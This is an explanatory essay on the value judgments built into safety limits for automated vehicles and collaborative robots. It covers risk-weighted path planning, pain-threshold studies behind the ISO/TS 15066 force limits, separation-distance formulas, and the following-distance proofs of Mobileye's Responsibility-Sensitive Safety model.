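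An automated vehicle also isn't safe enough just because it avoids blame for crashes. A robotaxi that brakes for no visible reason may be hit from behind twice as often as a human-driven car, with the other driver at fault every time. Koopman and Widen therefore want to compare automated vehicles with human-driven ones on both the crashes they cause and all the crashes they are in. This matters for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules from the company Mobileye that defines when an automated car is not to blame.

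The total is also hard to measure. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times that on the safest. A new robotaxi on city streets in fine weather will look safer against the average for human drivers, which includes older cars and snow, than it would in a like-for-like comparison. Americans drive about 74 million miles per road death, so even a fleet with no deaths would need roughly three times that distance, or 222 million miles, to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate is no worse. Robotaxi companies claimed perhaps one to three million miles each when Koopman and Widen wrote. Fleets have grown since, but software updates keep changing the system that those miles are supposed to evaluate.

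If a company adds automatic emergency braking, which prevents many crashes, and then a computer driver that causes some, the car could still be safer than the national average while being less safe than the same car with a person driving. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. They cite an analysis by Goodall in which early adopters of one automation feature crashed an estimated 11 percent more often with it on than with it off, although their cars still did much better than the US fleet.

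Koopman and Widen suggest a simple constraint for crashes that a vehicle cannot avoid. Once the software predicts that the vehicle will probably hurt someone, it may brake or steer to reduce the harm, but may not choose a path that hurts anyone who was not already in danger. The vehicle could not swerve away from a tree into a pedestrian, even to save several passengers. An engineer could write this rule into a safety envelope, and the vehicle would not need a model of anyone's preferences to follow it. Choosing the rule still means taking a side in a moral dispute, because a utilitarian would accept the swerve if it saved enough people. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that the rule may not be optimal by utilitarian standards, but defend it as consistent with the German guidelines and usable until people agree on something better.

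### Risk against traffic flow

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) observes that urban speed limits and rules on safe distances already implicitly weigh acceptable risk against values such as traffic flow. On a two-kilometer street, lowering the limit from 50 to 30 kilometers per hour lengthens the trip from 2.4 to 4 minutes for a car driving at the limit and cuts its kinetic energy by 64 percent. These figures don't settle whether the added safety is worth the extra 1.6 minutes, so a city council has to make that judgment.

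Geisslinger and colleagues put this trade-off into the software that plans a vehicle's path. At each step, the planner generates many possible paths and calculates the risk of each one to every road user nearby. Risk here is the probability of a collision, p, multiplied by the estimated harm, H, on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm depends mainly on how abruptly a person's speed changes. For two road users A and B with masses m and speeds v, who meet at an angle α, the change for A is:

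Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

Suppose a 1,500-kilogram car traveling at 50 kilometers per hour hits a cyclist traveling at 20 in the same direction, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kilograms. The cyclist's speed changes by about 28 kilometers per hour and the car's by less than 2. The team uses US crash data to estimate the relationship between speed change and serious injury, separately for people inside and outside vehicles. It leaves out age and gender, and chooses not to rank death against a lifelong injury.

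This part of the model can be read fairly well as value-free, but the planner also needs a maximum acceptable risk, R_max. If a path would expose someone to more risk than R_max, the vehicle may take it only when there is no acceptable alternative. For example, it would stay behind a cyclist if overtaking were too risky. If every available path is too risky, the planner considers only risk, not comfort or travel time. R_max cannot be zero because every drive carries some risk, so the vehicle would never move. The team takes the current safety of human drivers as a first indication of where to set R_max, but expects that automated vehicles will have to be much safer to be widely accepted. It wants society to debate how much risk to accept in exchange for mobility.

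Among acceptable paths, the planner adds up the costs of risk, comfort and mobility. The risk cost combines four principles:

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

J_B is the average risk to everyone, J_E the average difference between people's risks, and J_M the worst harm that anyone could suffer, largely regardless of its probability. J_R reduces the weight given to people responsible for the danger. The weights w determine how much each principle counts.

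An example with one cyclist and one motorist, leaving out the last two terms, shows what the weights do. One path gives the cyclist a risk of 0.004 and the motorist none, so the average is 0.002 and the difference is 0.004. Another gives each of them a risk of 0.0025, so the average is higher but there is no difference. The planner picks the first path if w_E is less than one-eighth of w_B, and the second if it is more. Crash data cannot determine the right ratio, because choosing it means judging how much extra total risk a fairer distribution is worth.

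The responsibility term is more contentious. It is partly meant to discourage people from stepping in front of automated vehicles because they know the vehicles will stop. But a child who chases a ball into the road breaks the same rule as an adult who steps out expecting the vehicle to stop. The team always keeps the discount below 100 percent, the level at which the planner would give the person no weight, and leaves its size for each kind of violation to further research and deliberation.

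### An ODD with a ranking of goals

A conventional ODD records the outcome of such decisions but not the reasons. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "value-aligned ODD" that also records the priorities. Its two parts are a scope, which ranks the goals the vehicle may sacrifice on its own, and a domain, which sets conditions for entering, remaining and leaving, each with a level of confidence the vehicle must reach. When it leaves, the vehicle passes control to another value-aligned ODD or to a named authority, such as the driver or a remote operator.

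In one highway example, the vehicle has a mode in which it may trade off lower emissions, shorter travel time and smoother traffic. The three goals rank equally, so the vehicle may favor whichever suits the situation. It can enter this mode only if it does not plan to leave the highway within 60 seconds. The driver has said that the trip may take up to 20 percent longer. If the vehicle is 85 percent confident that the delay will exceed this limit, it asks the driver what to do. If it is 70 percent confident that it must exit within 30 seconds, it hands over control.

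Rakow and colleagues also describe how developers could identify the values. They start with rough assumptions about what people care about, simulate encounters, look for cases where the vehicle's plan conflicts with those assumptions, and discuss those cases with the people affected. Cyclists might report that a legal overtaking distance still feels intimidating, and that spray from a wet road makes it worse. The developers could then forbid close overtaking, rank travel time lower, or give the vehicle a way to detect the discomfort. Forbidding close overtaking would produce an ordinary distance limit, but the developers would have a record of the reason for it.

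The vehicle carries a ranking of goals, so it represents some human values at runtime, which a geofence or a force limit does not. People still write the ranking at design time, and how to adapt it to changing rules is unresolved. The proposal is a framework with worked examples, so it provides no evidence yet that such vehicles would drive better. It also has no settled test for whether a vehicle has upheld a value that it is allowed to override. Rakow and colleagues suggest approximations, such as requiring the vehicle to put environmental concerns before efficiency for more than half of the distance it travels.

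## Pain experiments behind the force limits

Regulators can compare an automated vehicle with a careful human driver, but committees had no similar benchmark for how hard a robot arm may press on a worker's hand. Researchers therefore pressed on volunteers and recorded when the pressure began to hurt. The standards for power and force limiting draw on these pain thresholds. The researchers described their methods in enough detail for readers to tell which parts of a limit were measured and which were chosen.

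### Pressing until it hurts

The University of Mainz ran the first large study for the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), the umbrella body of Germany's workplace accident insurers. DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* reports tests on 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66, including 57 men and 40 metalworkers. An algometer, a machine that measures sensitivity to pressure, pushed a small square plunger with rounded edges against 29 places on the body. The force rose steadily until the volunteer pressed a button to signal that it had become painful.

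Pain thresholds varied widely from person to person. At the chewing muscle, the median threshold was 15 newtons, the 10th percentile was 9 and the 90th was 26. At the tip of the index finger, the median was 58 newtons, the 10th percentile was 35 and the 90th was 102. Men and metalworkers had higher thresholds than the other volunteers, while age made little difference. The researchers found 16 small bruises in 12,047 measurements and concluded that pain thresholds were a safe limit for healthy people. They warned that the results do not readily apply to people who are ill.

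DGUV passed the results to the international standards committee and left it to decide how to use them. According to DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015), the people working on the standard then chose pressure values from the distribution.

Mainz supplied only part of the table in ISO/TS 15066. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* that the Mainz data cover pressure when a fairly sharp part of the robot clamps the body. The limits for blunt contact and for impacts were estimates from published literature, and the committee treated them as preliminary. For impacts shorter than half a second, it allowed at least twice the clamping force. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) report in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 adopted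 the limits unchanged, including the preliminary ones.

### Clamps and pendulums

Fraunhofer IFF, a research institute in Magdeburg, ran three studies between 2015 and 2019 to replace the estimates with measurements. It tested 112 people at 28 places on the body and collected about 29,000 observations. In the clamping tests, an experimenter turned a hand crank to increase the force, and the volunteer held a switch that could immediately release the load. In the impact tests, a pendulum struck a strapped-down body part slightly faster each time until the volunteer said "stop". The team set the pain threshold at the midpoint between the last painless blow and the first painful one. Volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so they would not tense their muscles before a blow.

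The team used an aluminum block 14 millimeters square for semi-sharp contact and a soft disc 30 millimeters across for blunt contact. Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, give these pain thresholds for the soft disc, in newtons:

| Place on the body | Lowest, clamping | Median, clamping | 75th percentile, clamping | 75th percentile, impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chewing muscle | 4 | 22 | 51 | 71 |
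| Breastbone | 10 | 59 | 90 | 111 |
| Back of the non-dominant hand | 21 | 107 | 143 | 253 |
| Tip of the non-dominant index finger | 10 | 100 | 159 | 411 |

These results show a weakness in the rule that allows an impact to be twice as forceful as a clamp. The measured ratio was about 1.2 at the breastbone, where doubling is too generous, and 2.6 at the fingertip, where it is too strict. A committee can correct this kind of error with better data, whatever its members think about how much pain is acceptable.

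Fraunhofer tested a control group of 11 people in the same way as Mainz and found similar forces but much lower pressures. For the vertebra at the base of the neck, the limit from the Mainz data is 210 newtons per square centimeter, while the control group's results give 70. Behrens and Pliske doubted that the Mainz figures were people's actual pain thresholds and recommended their own for future standards. They noted that a South Korean study had results similar to theirs. But the control group was small, and the pressure film did not cover the whole face of the block, so part of each reading was an estimate.

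Researchers at Kyung Hee University in South Korea later tested impacts without strapping people down, which is closer to what happens in a factory. In the clinical trial described in *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* (2024), a pendulum of about 13 kilograms struck 37 men aged 19 to 32 on the shoulder muscle and the thigh. The researchers raised the speed in small steps from 0.8 to at most 2 meters per second. A wedge generally caused pain at a lower force than a rounded cylinder did. Two volunteers had reddened skin after the wedge hit their thighs, but nobody bruised.

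The limits from this trial were higher than Fraunhofer's and lower than those in ISO/TS 15066. The team attributed the gap with Fraunhofer to the straps and the shape of the contact surface, and possibly to the all-male group. The trial doesn't settle which figure is right for a shoulder, but it suggests that a single force limit for each body part omits important factors, because the force at which a person feels pain depends on what hits them and whether they can move away.

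### Three in four would already feel pain

The Fraunhofer and Kyung Hee teams both set their proposed limits at the 75th percentile of the pain thresholds. A reader could easily take this to mean that the limit spares 75 percent of people from pain, but it means nearly the opposite. People feel pain once the force passes their own threshold, and three-quarters of the thresholds lie below the 75th percentile. At the limit, about three-quarters of the subjects would already report pain, and only the least sensitive quarter would not. (In the Fraunhofer tables these are strictly shares of measurements, because the team tested most places several times on each person.)

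Setting force limits at the 75th percentile of pain thresholds is hard to reconcile with the aim of ISO/TS 15066 that incidental contact should cause neither pain nor injury. Behrens and colleagues chose that percentile because the existing limits for semi-sharp clamping already used it. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds* reports that researchers recorded very few mild injuries when they kept to this threshold.

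The absence of injuries is weaker evidence than it seems, because the volunteers stopped at their own pain thresholds. Most of them never experienced the force that a limit set at the 75th percentile would allow a robot to apply to them. The experiments show that people can generally bear a force up to the point where it hurts them, but not that sensitive people can safely bear a force set by the thresholds of less sensitive ones.

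*Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (2022) provides better evidence because it tested volunteers past the onset of pain, up to the most they could bear. The 75th percentile for pain onset was below the ISO/TS 15066 limits, and the 75th percentile for maximum bearable pain was above them. Very few of the volunteers who reached their maximum had even minor bruises. So the limits probably protect most healthy adults from injury, but they don't protect most of them from pain.

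The data would support a stricter choice equally well. Behrens and colleagues found that a log-logistic curve best fitted most of their samples. It gives the share of people who report pain at a force of y or less as

F(y) = 1 / (1 + (y/m)^−α),

where m is the median threshold and α determines how steeply the share rises. For a clamp on the back of the non-dominant hand, the median is 107 newtons and the 75th percentile is 143, which makes α about 3.7. On this curve, 10 percent of people would report pain at about 59 newtons. A committee that wanted to spare nine people in ten would have to set the limit there, at about two-fifths of the force that the 75th percentile allows.

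### Whose pain the limits describe

Men had higher pain thresholds than women in some parts of the body, so a limit also depends on the assumed share of men in the workforce. Behrens and colleagues set that share at 70 percent in their formula wherever they judged sex to matter. They noted that women make up less than 30 percent of the European manufacturing workforce, so this assumption gives women slightly more weight than their actual share would. Even so, in an all-female workshop, more than three-quarters of the workers could be expected to feel pain at a limit calculated this way.

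The formula works for any percentile and any share of men, so someone has to choose both numbers before it can produce a limit. The measurements do not determine either choice. A company could calculate separate limits for an all-female team, but a committee that writes one table for every factory has to choose a single mix of men and women.

Both German studies recruited working-age adults and excluded people whose health could have complicated the tests or distorted the results. These exclusions were necessary to protect the volunteers, but they left little evidence about how well the limits apply to workers with nerve disorders. The Fraunhofer team also did not test women on the chest muscle, out of respect for personal boundaries, so its limit for that muscle is based only on data from men.

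Fraunhofer did not test volunteers' neck muscles because nerves that control vital functions run close to them, and the study's physicians thought that a blow could make a volunteer lose consciousness and fall. The team instead estimated the limit from other parts of the body. In 2019, Behrens and Pliske multiplied the value for the chewing muscle by 1.1 and got 60 newtons for clamping. In 2022, Behrens and colleagues multiplied the value for the temple by 1.2 instead. With the 2019 temple value of 70 newtons, the later method gives 84 newtons, which is 40 percent more than the earlier estimate. Both estimates are reasonable guesses, but in a table either would look as exact as a limit based on 200 measurements.

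### Pain or injury

The biggest choice is to set the limits at the onset of pain rather than injury. Behrens and colleagues cited early studies in which bruising or swelling began at about three times the force that first caused pain. They asked whether a pain limit is too conservative to justify the lost productivity, and called for a discussion about including the onset of injury in future standards. They did not claim that this question could be answered from their measurements.

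German accident insurers already use both thresholds. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* states that the acceptable strain depends on the risk of collision in the application, and that the threshold is either the onset of pain or the onset of injury, meaning swelling or a minor bruise. DGUV's 2015 summary of the Mainz study classes low-level contact of this kind as an unpleasant strain, not an injury. The distinction makes sense for an insurer, which pays for injuries, but it may matter less to a worker who receives the same painful knock every day.

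The factor of three is uncertain. DGUV wrote in its account of the 2011 pilot project for the Mainz study that pain thresholds generally lie close to the onset of injury. The 16 bruises in Mainz appeared even though the volunteers could stop the load when it hurt, and DGUV counts a minor bruise as the onset of injury. The bruises appeared only from the second round of measurements, so repeated pressure may have contributed. None of the Fraunhofer volunteers had even a slight injury. In 2022, Behrens and colleagues knew of only one pilot study that had examined the onset of injury in several people.

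Researchers could reduce this uncertainty only by bruising volunteers. With a precise factor, a committee would know how much more force a limit based on injury would allow, but it would still have to decide whether a faster robot is worth more frequent pain.

### From a force to a speed

Robot programmers usually need a speed limit, because by the time the arm touches someone it may be too late to reduce the force. Zanella and colleagues derive it by treating the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them. The spring stands for soft tissue. The robot hits a stationary body part at speed v, the tissue compresses, and the two masses briefly move together at the moment of greatest compression. The kinetic energy lost up to that moment is stored in the tissue:

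½ μ v² = F² / (2k)

Here F is the peak force, k is the stiffness of the body part, and μ is the reduced mass of the pair, which is m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H) for a robot of effective mass m_R and a body part of effective mass m_H. Effective mass is the mass that takes part in the collision, which can differ from what a scale would show. ISO/TS 15066 counts the thigh as 75 kilograms, for instance, because a standing person cannot pull the leg back. Solving the equation for speed gives

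v = F / √(μk).

Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces*, give the ISO/TS 15066 values for the back of the non-dominant hand as force limits of 280 newtons for an impact and 140 for a clamp, and a stiffness k of 75 newtons per millimeter (75,000 newtons per meter). If the robot has an effective mass of 10 kilograms and the hand 0.6, their reduced mass μ is 10 × 0.6 / 10.6, or about 0.57 kilograms. The square root of μk is then about 206, and dividing the impact limit of 280 by 206 gives a speed limit of about 1.4 meters per second.

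If the hand is trapped against a table, ISO/TS 15066 lowers the force limit to 140 newtons, which would halve the speed limit to about 0.7 meters per second. Zanella and colleagues argue that the calculation should also treat the hand as infinitely heavy, because it can't recoil. The reduced mass then equals the robot's full 10 kilograms, and the speed limit falls to 0.16 meters per second.

The face has a tighter limit still. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists 65 newtons, the same stiffness as the hand and an effective mass of 4.4 kilograms. The last column below shows what the same robot could do if a committee tripled the force, as it might if it replaced the pain line with an injury line:

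| Contact | Force limit | Speed limit | Speed limit with three times the force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand, free to recoil | 280 N | 1.4 m/s | 4.1 m/s |
| Hand, trapped | 140 N | 0.16 m/s | 0.48 m/s |
| Face, free to recoil | 65 N | 0.14 m/s | 0.41 m/s |

Speed is proportional to force, so tripling the force limit triples the allowed speed. An arm that carries a part one meter past a place where it could trap a hand needs about six seconds under the present limit and two under the tripled one. The column is an illustration, since some ISO limits are already above the measured onset of pain, and tripling them could exceed the onset of injury. But the proportion holds for any starting value, so the choice to base limits on pain or on injury is also a choice about productivity. Zanella and colleagues note that a robot left switched off would trivially meet the safety requirement.

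In the same table, whether a hand can be trapped changes the speed limit by a factor of more than eight, which is more than the difference between the pain and injury limits. An integrator who changes the layout so that a hand can't get caught may therefore be able to run the robot much faster without asking anyone to accept more pain.

Some of the remaining error in the formula is purely technical. ISO/TS 15066 estimates the robot's effective mass as its load plus half the mass of its moving parts, but the true value depends on the arm's posture and the direction of impact. Zanella and colleagues point out that this makes the speed limit too low in some postures and too high in others. Svarny and colleagues measured 2,250 collisions with three robots, with and without protective padding, and found that in some cases the robot could move up to four times as fast as ISO/TS 15066 allows and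 stay within the force limit. Better models and on-site measurements could allow some of that extra speed at the same level of pain.

### What volunteers can and cannot settle

Experiments like these can establish which parts of the body are more sensitive, how much the shape and duration of a contact matter, and roughly what share of healthy adults would report pain at a given force. They support the view that the limits are value-free in one respect, because once a committee has chosen a share, a population and a threshold, the rest can be measured.

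However, the measurements depend on people's reports of what they feel. Behrens and colleagues acknowledge that emotional and neural factors affect pain thresholds, which raises a question about how objective the limits are. The volunteers had agreed to the tests, expected the load and could end it at any moment. A worker concentrating on another task has none of that control, and the studies did not test whether the same push would then feel worse. They also did not test the effects of slight knocks repeated over years.

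The value judgment in these limits matters because people who agree that robots shouldn't hurt workers, as almost everyone does, could still disagree about how much force to allow. Their agreement rules out a robot that breaks bones, but it leaves a wide range of possible limits for a clamp on the back of the hand. In data from the same volunteers, a limit that spares nine people in ten from pain is about 59 newtons. A limit at three times the 75th percentile, where bruising might begin, is about 430 newtons and allows the robot to move seven times as fast.

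## What the mathematical proofs guarantee and what they assume about people

A force limit protects a worker while a robot is touching them. Speed and separation monitoring is meant to prevent contact, so engineers must calculate how far a person can move while the robot is stopping. They can prove that the resulting separation distance is sufficient, and researchers have proved similar results for automated vehicles. These proofs are good evidence for the value-free reading, because a theorem holds whatever anyone wants. But each proof assumes something about how people move.

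### How much space a robot needs to stop

ISO/TS 15066 calculates a protective separation distance. When the gap between a person and the robot shrinks to this distance, the robot has to begin stopping. Written compactly, the formula is

S = v_h (T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + D + C + Z.

The first term is the distance the person covers, approaching at speed v_h, during the time the system takes to react, T_r, and the time the robot then takes to stop, T_s. The second term is the distance the robot travels at speed v_r before it starts to brake, and D is its braking distance. C allows for how far a person can reach past the point where the sensor detects them, since a scanner at ankle height detects a leg but not an outstretched arm. Z covers errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

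Unless the system measures the person's speed, the specification assumes that the person is moving straight toward the robot at 1.6 meters per second. This is the walking speed in ISO 13855, the standard engineers use to decide how far from a hazard to place light curtains and similar devices.

In this example, a robot arm moves toward a person at 1 meter per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and then brakes evenly to a stop in 0.3 seconds. The calculation allows 0.85 meters for reach and 0.1 meters for measurement errors. For a running person, it uses 4 meters per second, the highest jogging speed from a laboratory study listed in slides on automated driving by IEEE (2022), an engineering association.

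| Part of the distance | Person walking at 1.6 m/s | Person running at 4 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's approach | 0.64 m | 1.60 m |
| Robot before braking | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| Robot while braking | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Reach | 0.85 m | 0.85 m |
| Measurement errors | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| Total | 1.84 m | 2.80 m |

If the robot keeps only the distance calculated for a walking person and someone runs at it with an arm stretched out, their hand reaches the robot after about 0.2 seconds, while the robot is still moving at roughly 0.7 meters per second. The calculation is still correct, because it covers only people who approach at 1.6 meters per second or less. The 2010 edition of ISO 13855 explicitly excludes running, jumping and falling.

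Protecting runners would mean increasing the circle's radius from 1.84 meters to 2.80. The circle would then take up more than twice as much floor, and the robot would stop more often for people who were only walking past. Employers also tell workers not to run near machines. So the figure of 1.6 meters per second combines an estimate of how fast people move in factories with a rule that they shouldn't run there.

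### A safe distance between cars

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) introduced Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) model. Its simplest result is the distance a car must keep from a moving vehicle in front.

The formula describes a bad moment. The car in front brakes as hard as the rule assumes it can, at a rate B. The following car takes a response time ρ to react, and during that time it happens to be accelerating at a rate a. It then brakes at a rate of at least b until it stops. If v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f the speed of the front car, the minimum gap is

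d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B),

or zero if this comes out negative.

Take two cars traveling at 20 meters per second, or 72 kilometers per hour. Let the response time be 0.5 seconds, the acceleration 2 meters per second squared (m/s²) and the front car's braking 8 m/s². If the following car brakes at 4 m/s², the calculation goes as follows:

1. In half a second at its original speed, the rear car covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 meters.
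2. Its acceleration adds ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 0.25 meters and brings it to 21 meters per second.
3. It then needs 21² / (2 × 4) = 55.1 meters to stop.
4. The front car needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 meters to stop, which reduces the gap required.

The resulting gap is 40.4 meters. If the following car brakes at 6 m/s² instead, step 3 gives 36.75 meters and the gap falls to 22.0 meters.

The rear car brakes more gently than the front car, so once their speeds match, the front car is slower from then on and the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the beginning or at the end. It is positive at the beginning, and the formula makes it positive at the end, so the cars don't collide.

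Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend this to a whole journey by induction. Whenever the gap becomes too small, the rear car must make a "proper response", which means it starts braking within the response time and keeps braking until the gap is safe again. Each episode starts from a gap that is just sufficient, so it ends without a crash. No crash can happen between episodes because the gap is safe then.

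The proof holds whether b is 4 or 6, but the choice affects both traffic capacity and safety. If every car is 4.5 meters long and keeps exactly the minimum gap, a lane carries about 1,600 cars an hour when b is 4 and 2,700 when b is 6. But if a car keeps the 22-meter gap required when b is 6 and can brake at only 4 m/s² because the road is wet, in the worst case it hits the stationary car ahead at about 12 meters per second, or 44 kilometers per hour. This crash doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies only to cars that can brake at 6 m/s² when b is set to 6.

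People disagree on what b stands for. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022), an introduction to the logic of RSS, describes it as the hardest braking that is still comfortable. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) treats it as the least braking that the car is capable of. An engineer can measure a car's braking capability on a given road, but setting a comfort limit requires a judgment about how much jolting passengers should put up with in exchange for shorter gaps between cars.

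B, the front car's braking, is an assumption about someone else's car and driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a high value covers more of what could happen but makes the car behind extremely defensive. With no upper limit, that car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, which in the example means a gap of 65 meters. They want regulation to set such parameters at "reasonable values", because the parameters determine what drivers may assume about one another. According to IEEE's slides, Germany has set a value for B by allowing automated vehicles to assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². In the example, that raises the gap from 40.4 meters to 45.4.

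### Rules based on the duty of care

The following distance implements the first of five common-sense rules that RSS turns into mathematics:

1. Don't run into the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Wait for others to give you the right of way, and don't take it.
4. Be careful where your view is limited.
5. Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

The RSS rules are one interpretation of the duty of care, the tort law principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. The rules are precise enough that people can prove theorems about them, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning of "careful" depends on social norms, which change over time and which courts gradually clarify.

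"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" sets three goals for its interpretation of the law. The interpretation should match how people understand the law, it should produce useful driving, and engineers should be able to verify efficiently that a car follows it. To be useful, a car must not drive so defensively that it confuses other drivers and blocks traffic. For example, a car could wait to change lanes until it found a gap so large that nobody else had to adjust. The paper rejects this as overcautious "for most societies", which is a judgment about how much inconvenience drivers may impose on each other.

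The goal of verification also affected the content of the rules. When a car approaches fast from behind, RSS could have required the car in front to speed up a little to help avoid a collision. But the car in front might have to brake for another vehicle ahead at the same time, and the two duties would conflict. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain that resolving such conflicts would require considering all the vehicles together, which takes more computation and a different kind of proof. They instead chose duties that a car can calculate separately for each vehicle around it and then combine. This is a sensible engineering decision, but it means that drivers' duties to one another were chosen partly because they were easier to prove safe.

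Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, identify a drawback of this approach. They translated part of RSS into a deontic logic, a formal language for obligations and permissions, leaving out rules 4 and 5, which they considered too vague to formalize. They conclude that RSS allows a car to facilitate a crash between two other vehicles, because it makes a car responsible only for collisions between itself and others. For example, a car that keeps braking for no good reason may cause the driver behind it to brake too, and a third car may then hit the second.

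Their logic treats not refraining from something as the same as doing it, which is a demanding standard. Under RSS, the third driver is to blame for following too closely. RSS also includes a theorem that no collisions happen if everyone follows the rules, so somebody must have broken one. But that doesn't help the people in the second car, and a human driver who braked like this could reasonably be criticized for it.

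The "Utopia" theorem covers the ideal case in which everyone follows the rules. On a real highway, a car with vehicles on all sides can't avoid a crash if one of them swerves into it. RSS therefore guarantees only that a compliant car will not be responsible for a crash, and it defines a road user as responsible if they failed to give the proper response. Hasuo notes that vague boundaries of responsibility expose manufacturers to unexpected liability, and that many parties are trying to clarify them. Mobileye has a commercial interest in where those boundaries lie because it sells driving technology, which is a good reason to follow its advice and let regulators help set the parameters.

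### One death in a billion hours

RSS also has a numerical target of one death per billion hours of driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that human driving causes about one fatal accident per million hours, and they think it reasonable to assume that society will accept machine drivers only if the rate is a thousand times lower. Air bags and aviation standards inspired the figure, which they compare to the probability that an aircraft's wing comes off in flight. This is much stricter than matching a careful human driver, the comparison that British and UN rules use.

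The target helps explain why they wanted a proof. At an average of 30 miles per hour, a billion hours of driving is 30 billion miles, and testing would have to start over after each change to the planning software. A proof about driving decisions doesn't depend on driving those miles.

But the proof alone doesn't establish the billion-hour figure, because it assumes the car has the correct positions and speeds of other road users. If the sensors miss a cyclist, the car won't calculate a safe distance to that cyclist. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues address sensing separately, with redundant subsystems that they say engineers can validate on about 100,000 hours of recorded driving. Fewer hours are enough because the small probabilities of failure multiply. If two subsystems each made a dangerous mistake in one hour out of 32,000, and their mistakes were fully independent, both would fail in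 the same hour about once in a billion hours. Heavy rain could easily affect both at once, so engineers need separate evidence that the mistakes are independent.

The proof shows that a certain way of driving never causes a collision if its assumptions hold. The target limits how often the whole system may kill someone when those assumptions fail. Measurement can show whether a fleet meets the target, but the choice of a thousandfold improvement is based on a guess about what the public will tolerate.

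### A proof that a computer checked

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved their results on paper, where mistakes can go unnoticed. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, checked the following-distance result with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. In their model, both cars may accelerate or brake freely within fixed bounds while the gap is safe, but the rear car must brake when the gap is unsafe. The proof therefore covers every controller that meets these conditions. It relies on showing that, at every moment of the drive, the rear car would stop behind the front one if both started braking at the assumed rates.

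Strauss and Mitsch also proved that the distance is optimal. If the cars start any closer than the formula requires, some sequence of permitted behavior ends in a collision. They proved the same two results for two cars driving toward each other, where both have to brake.

The proof leaves the braking rates, acceleration and response time as symbols, so it doesn't settle how far apart cars ought to drive. It requires only that these values are positive and that the front car's maximum braking exceeds the rear car's minimum. In the example above, the optimal distance is 40.4 meters for a car that brakes at 4 m/s² and 22.0 meters for one that brakes at 6 m/s². Strauss and Mitsch recommend simulations to see how different parameters work out in practice.

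A machine-checked proof is still useful to engineers. Strauss and Mitsch used their proof to derive a monitor, a program that compares what a car does with what the proof permits. In one simulation, they gave the rear car a faulty controller that accelerated for one time step too long, and the car crashed. The monitor raised an alarm early enough that braking then would have prevented the collision.

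The proofs cover only some of what happens on a road. Strauss and Mitsch leave sideways movement to future research, and their model of motion does not include tire friction. Hasuo explains that each RSS rule applies to one type of situation, such as following or crossing, and that the number of situations is huge. A company can still use an incomplete set of rules in a safety filter, but the filter then protects the car only in the situations the rules cover. Hasuo adds that a proved rule stays proved, so the collection can only grow.

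Even a complete collection would need to exclude some events. Hasuo's example is a comet that hits the car in front and stops it instantly. No following distance based on braking allows for this, and nobody would blame the driver behind. The exclusion is uncontroversial, but like the assumption that no other driver will cut in recklessly, it sets aside something physically possible because the car would not be at fault.

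### When brakes and roads differ

Koopman and colleagues examined how well the distance formula works for real vehicles. Intel, which then owned Mobileye, funded the study and employed one of its co-authors, Weast. The study confirmed the formula for common situations but found that it could miss a crash during braking.

The problem arises when the rear car has better brakes. With the earlier speeds, acceleration and response time, but with the front car braking at 4 m/s² and the rear car at 8, the original formula gives a minimum gap of zero because the rear car needs so much less room to stop. But the rear car gets 0.75 meters closer during its half-second response, and another 1.1 meters closer before its stronger brakes bring it down to the front car's speed. If the cars started less than about 1.9 meters apart, they would collide, even though their calculated stopping points are far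 apart. Koopman and colleagues added a term that catches this case. The original theorem was correct because its proof assumed that the front car brakes harder, but a programmer who used the formula without that assumption would have introduced an error.

Differences between roads are a bigger problem. Koopman and colleagues calculated the required gap between two cars traveling at 25 meters per second (90 kilometers per hour) and found that it ranged from 1.4 to 727 meters, depending on how well each car could brake. The longest gap is for a car on ice following one with good grip. A company that wanted one distance that was safe in all conditions would have to keep its cars more than 700 meters apart, even on dry roads.

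In some situations, no fixed following distance can prevent a collision. In one example, a car slides down an icy valley road and up the other side. The car behind it has left a large gap, but it hits the ice too and slides to the bottom, where the first car slides back into it. Both drivers may have followed the rules until the road conditions changed.

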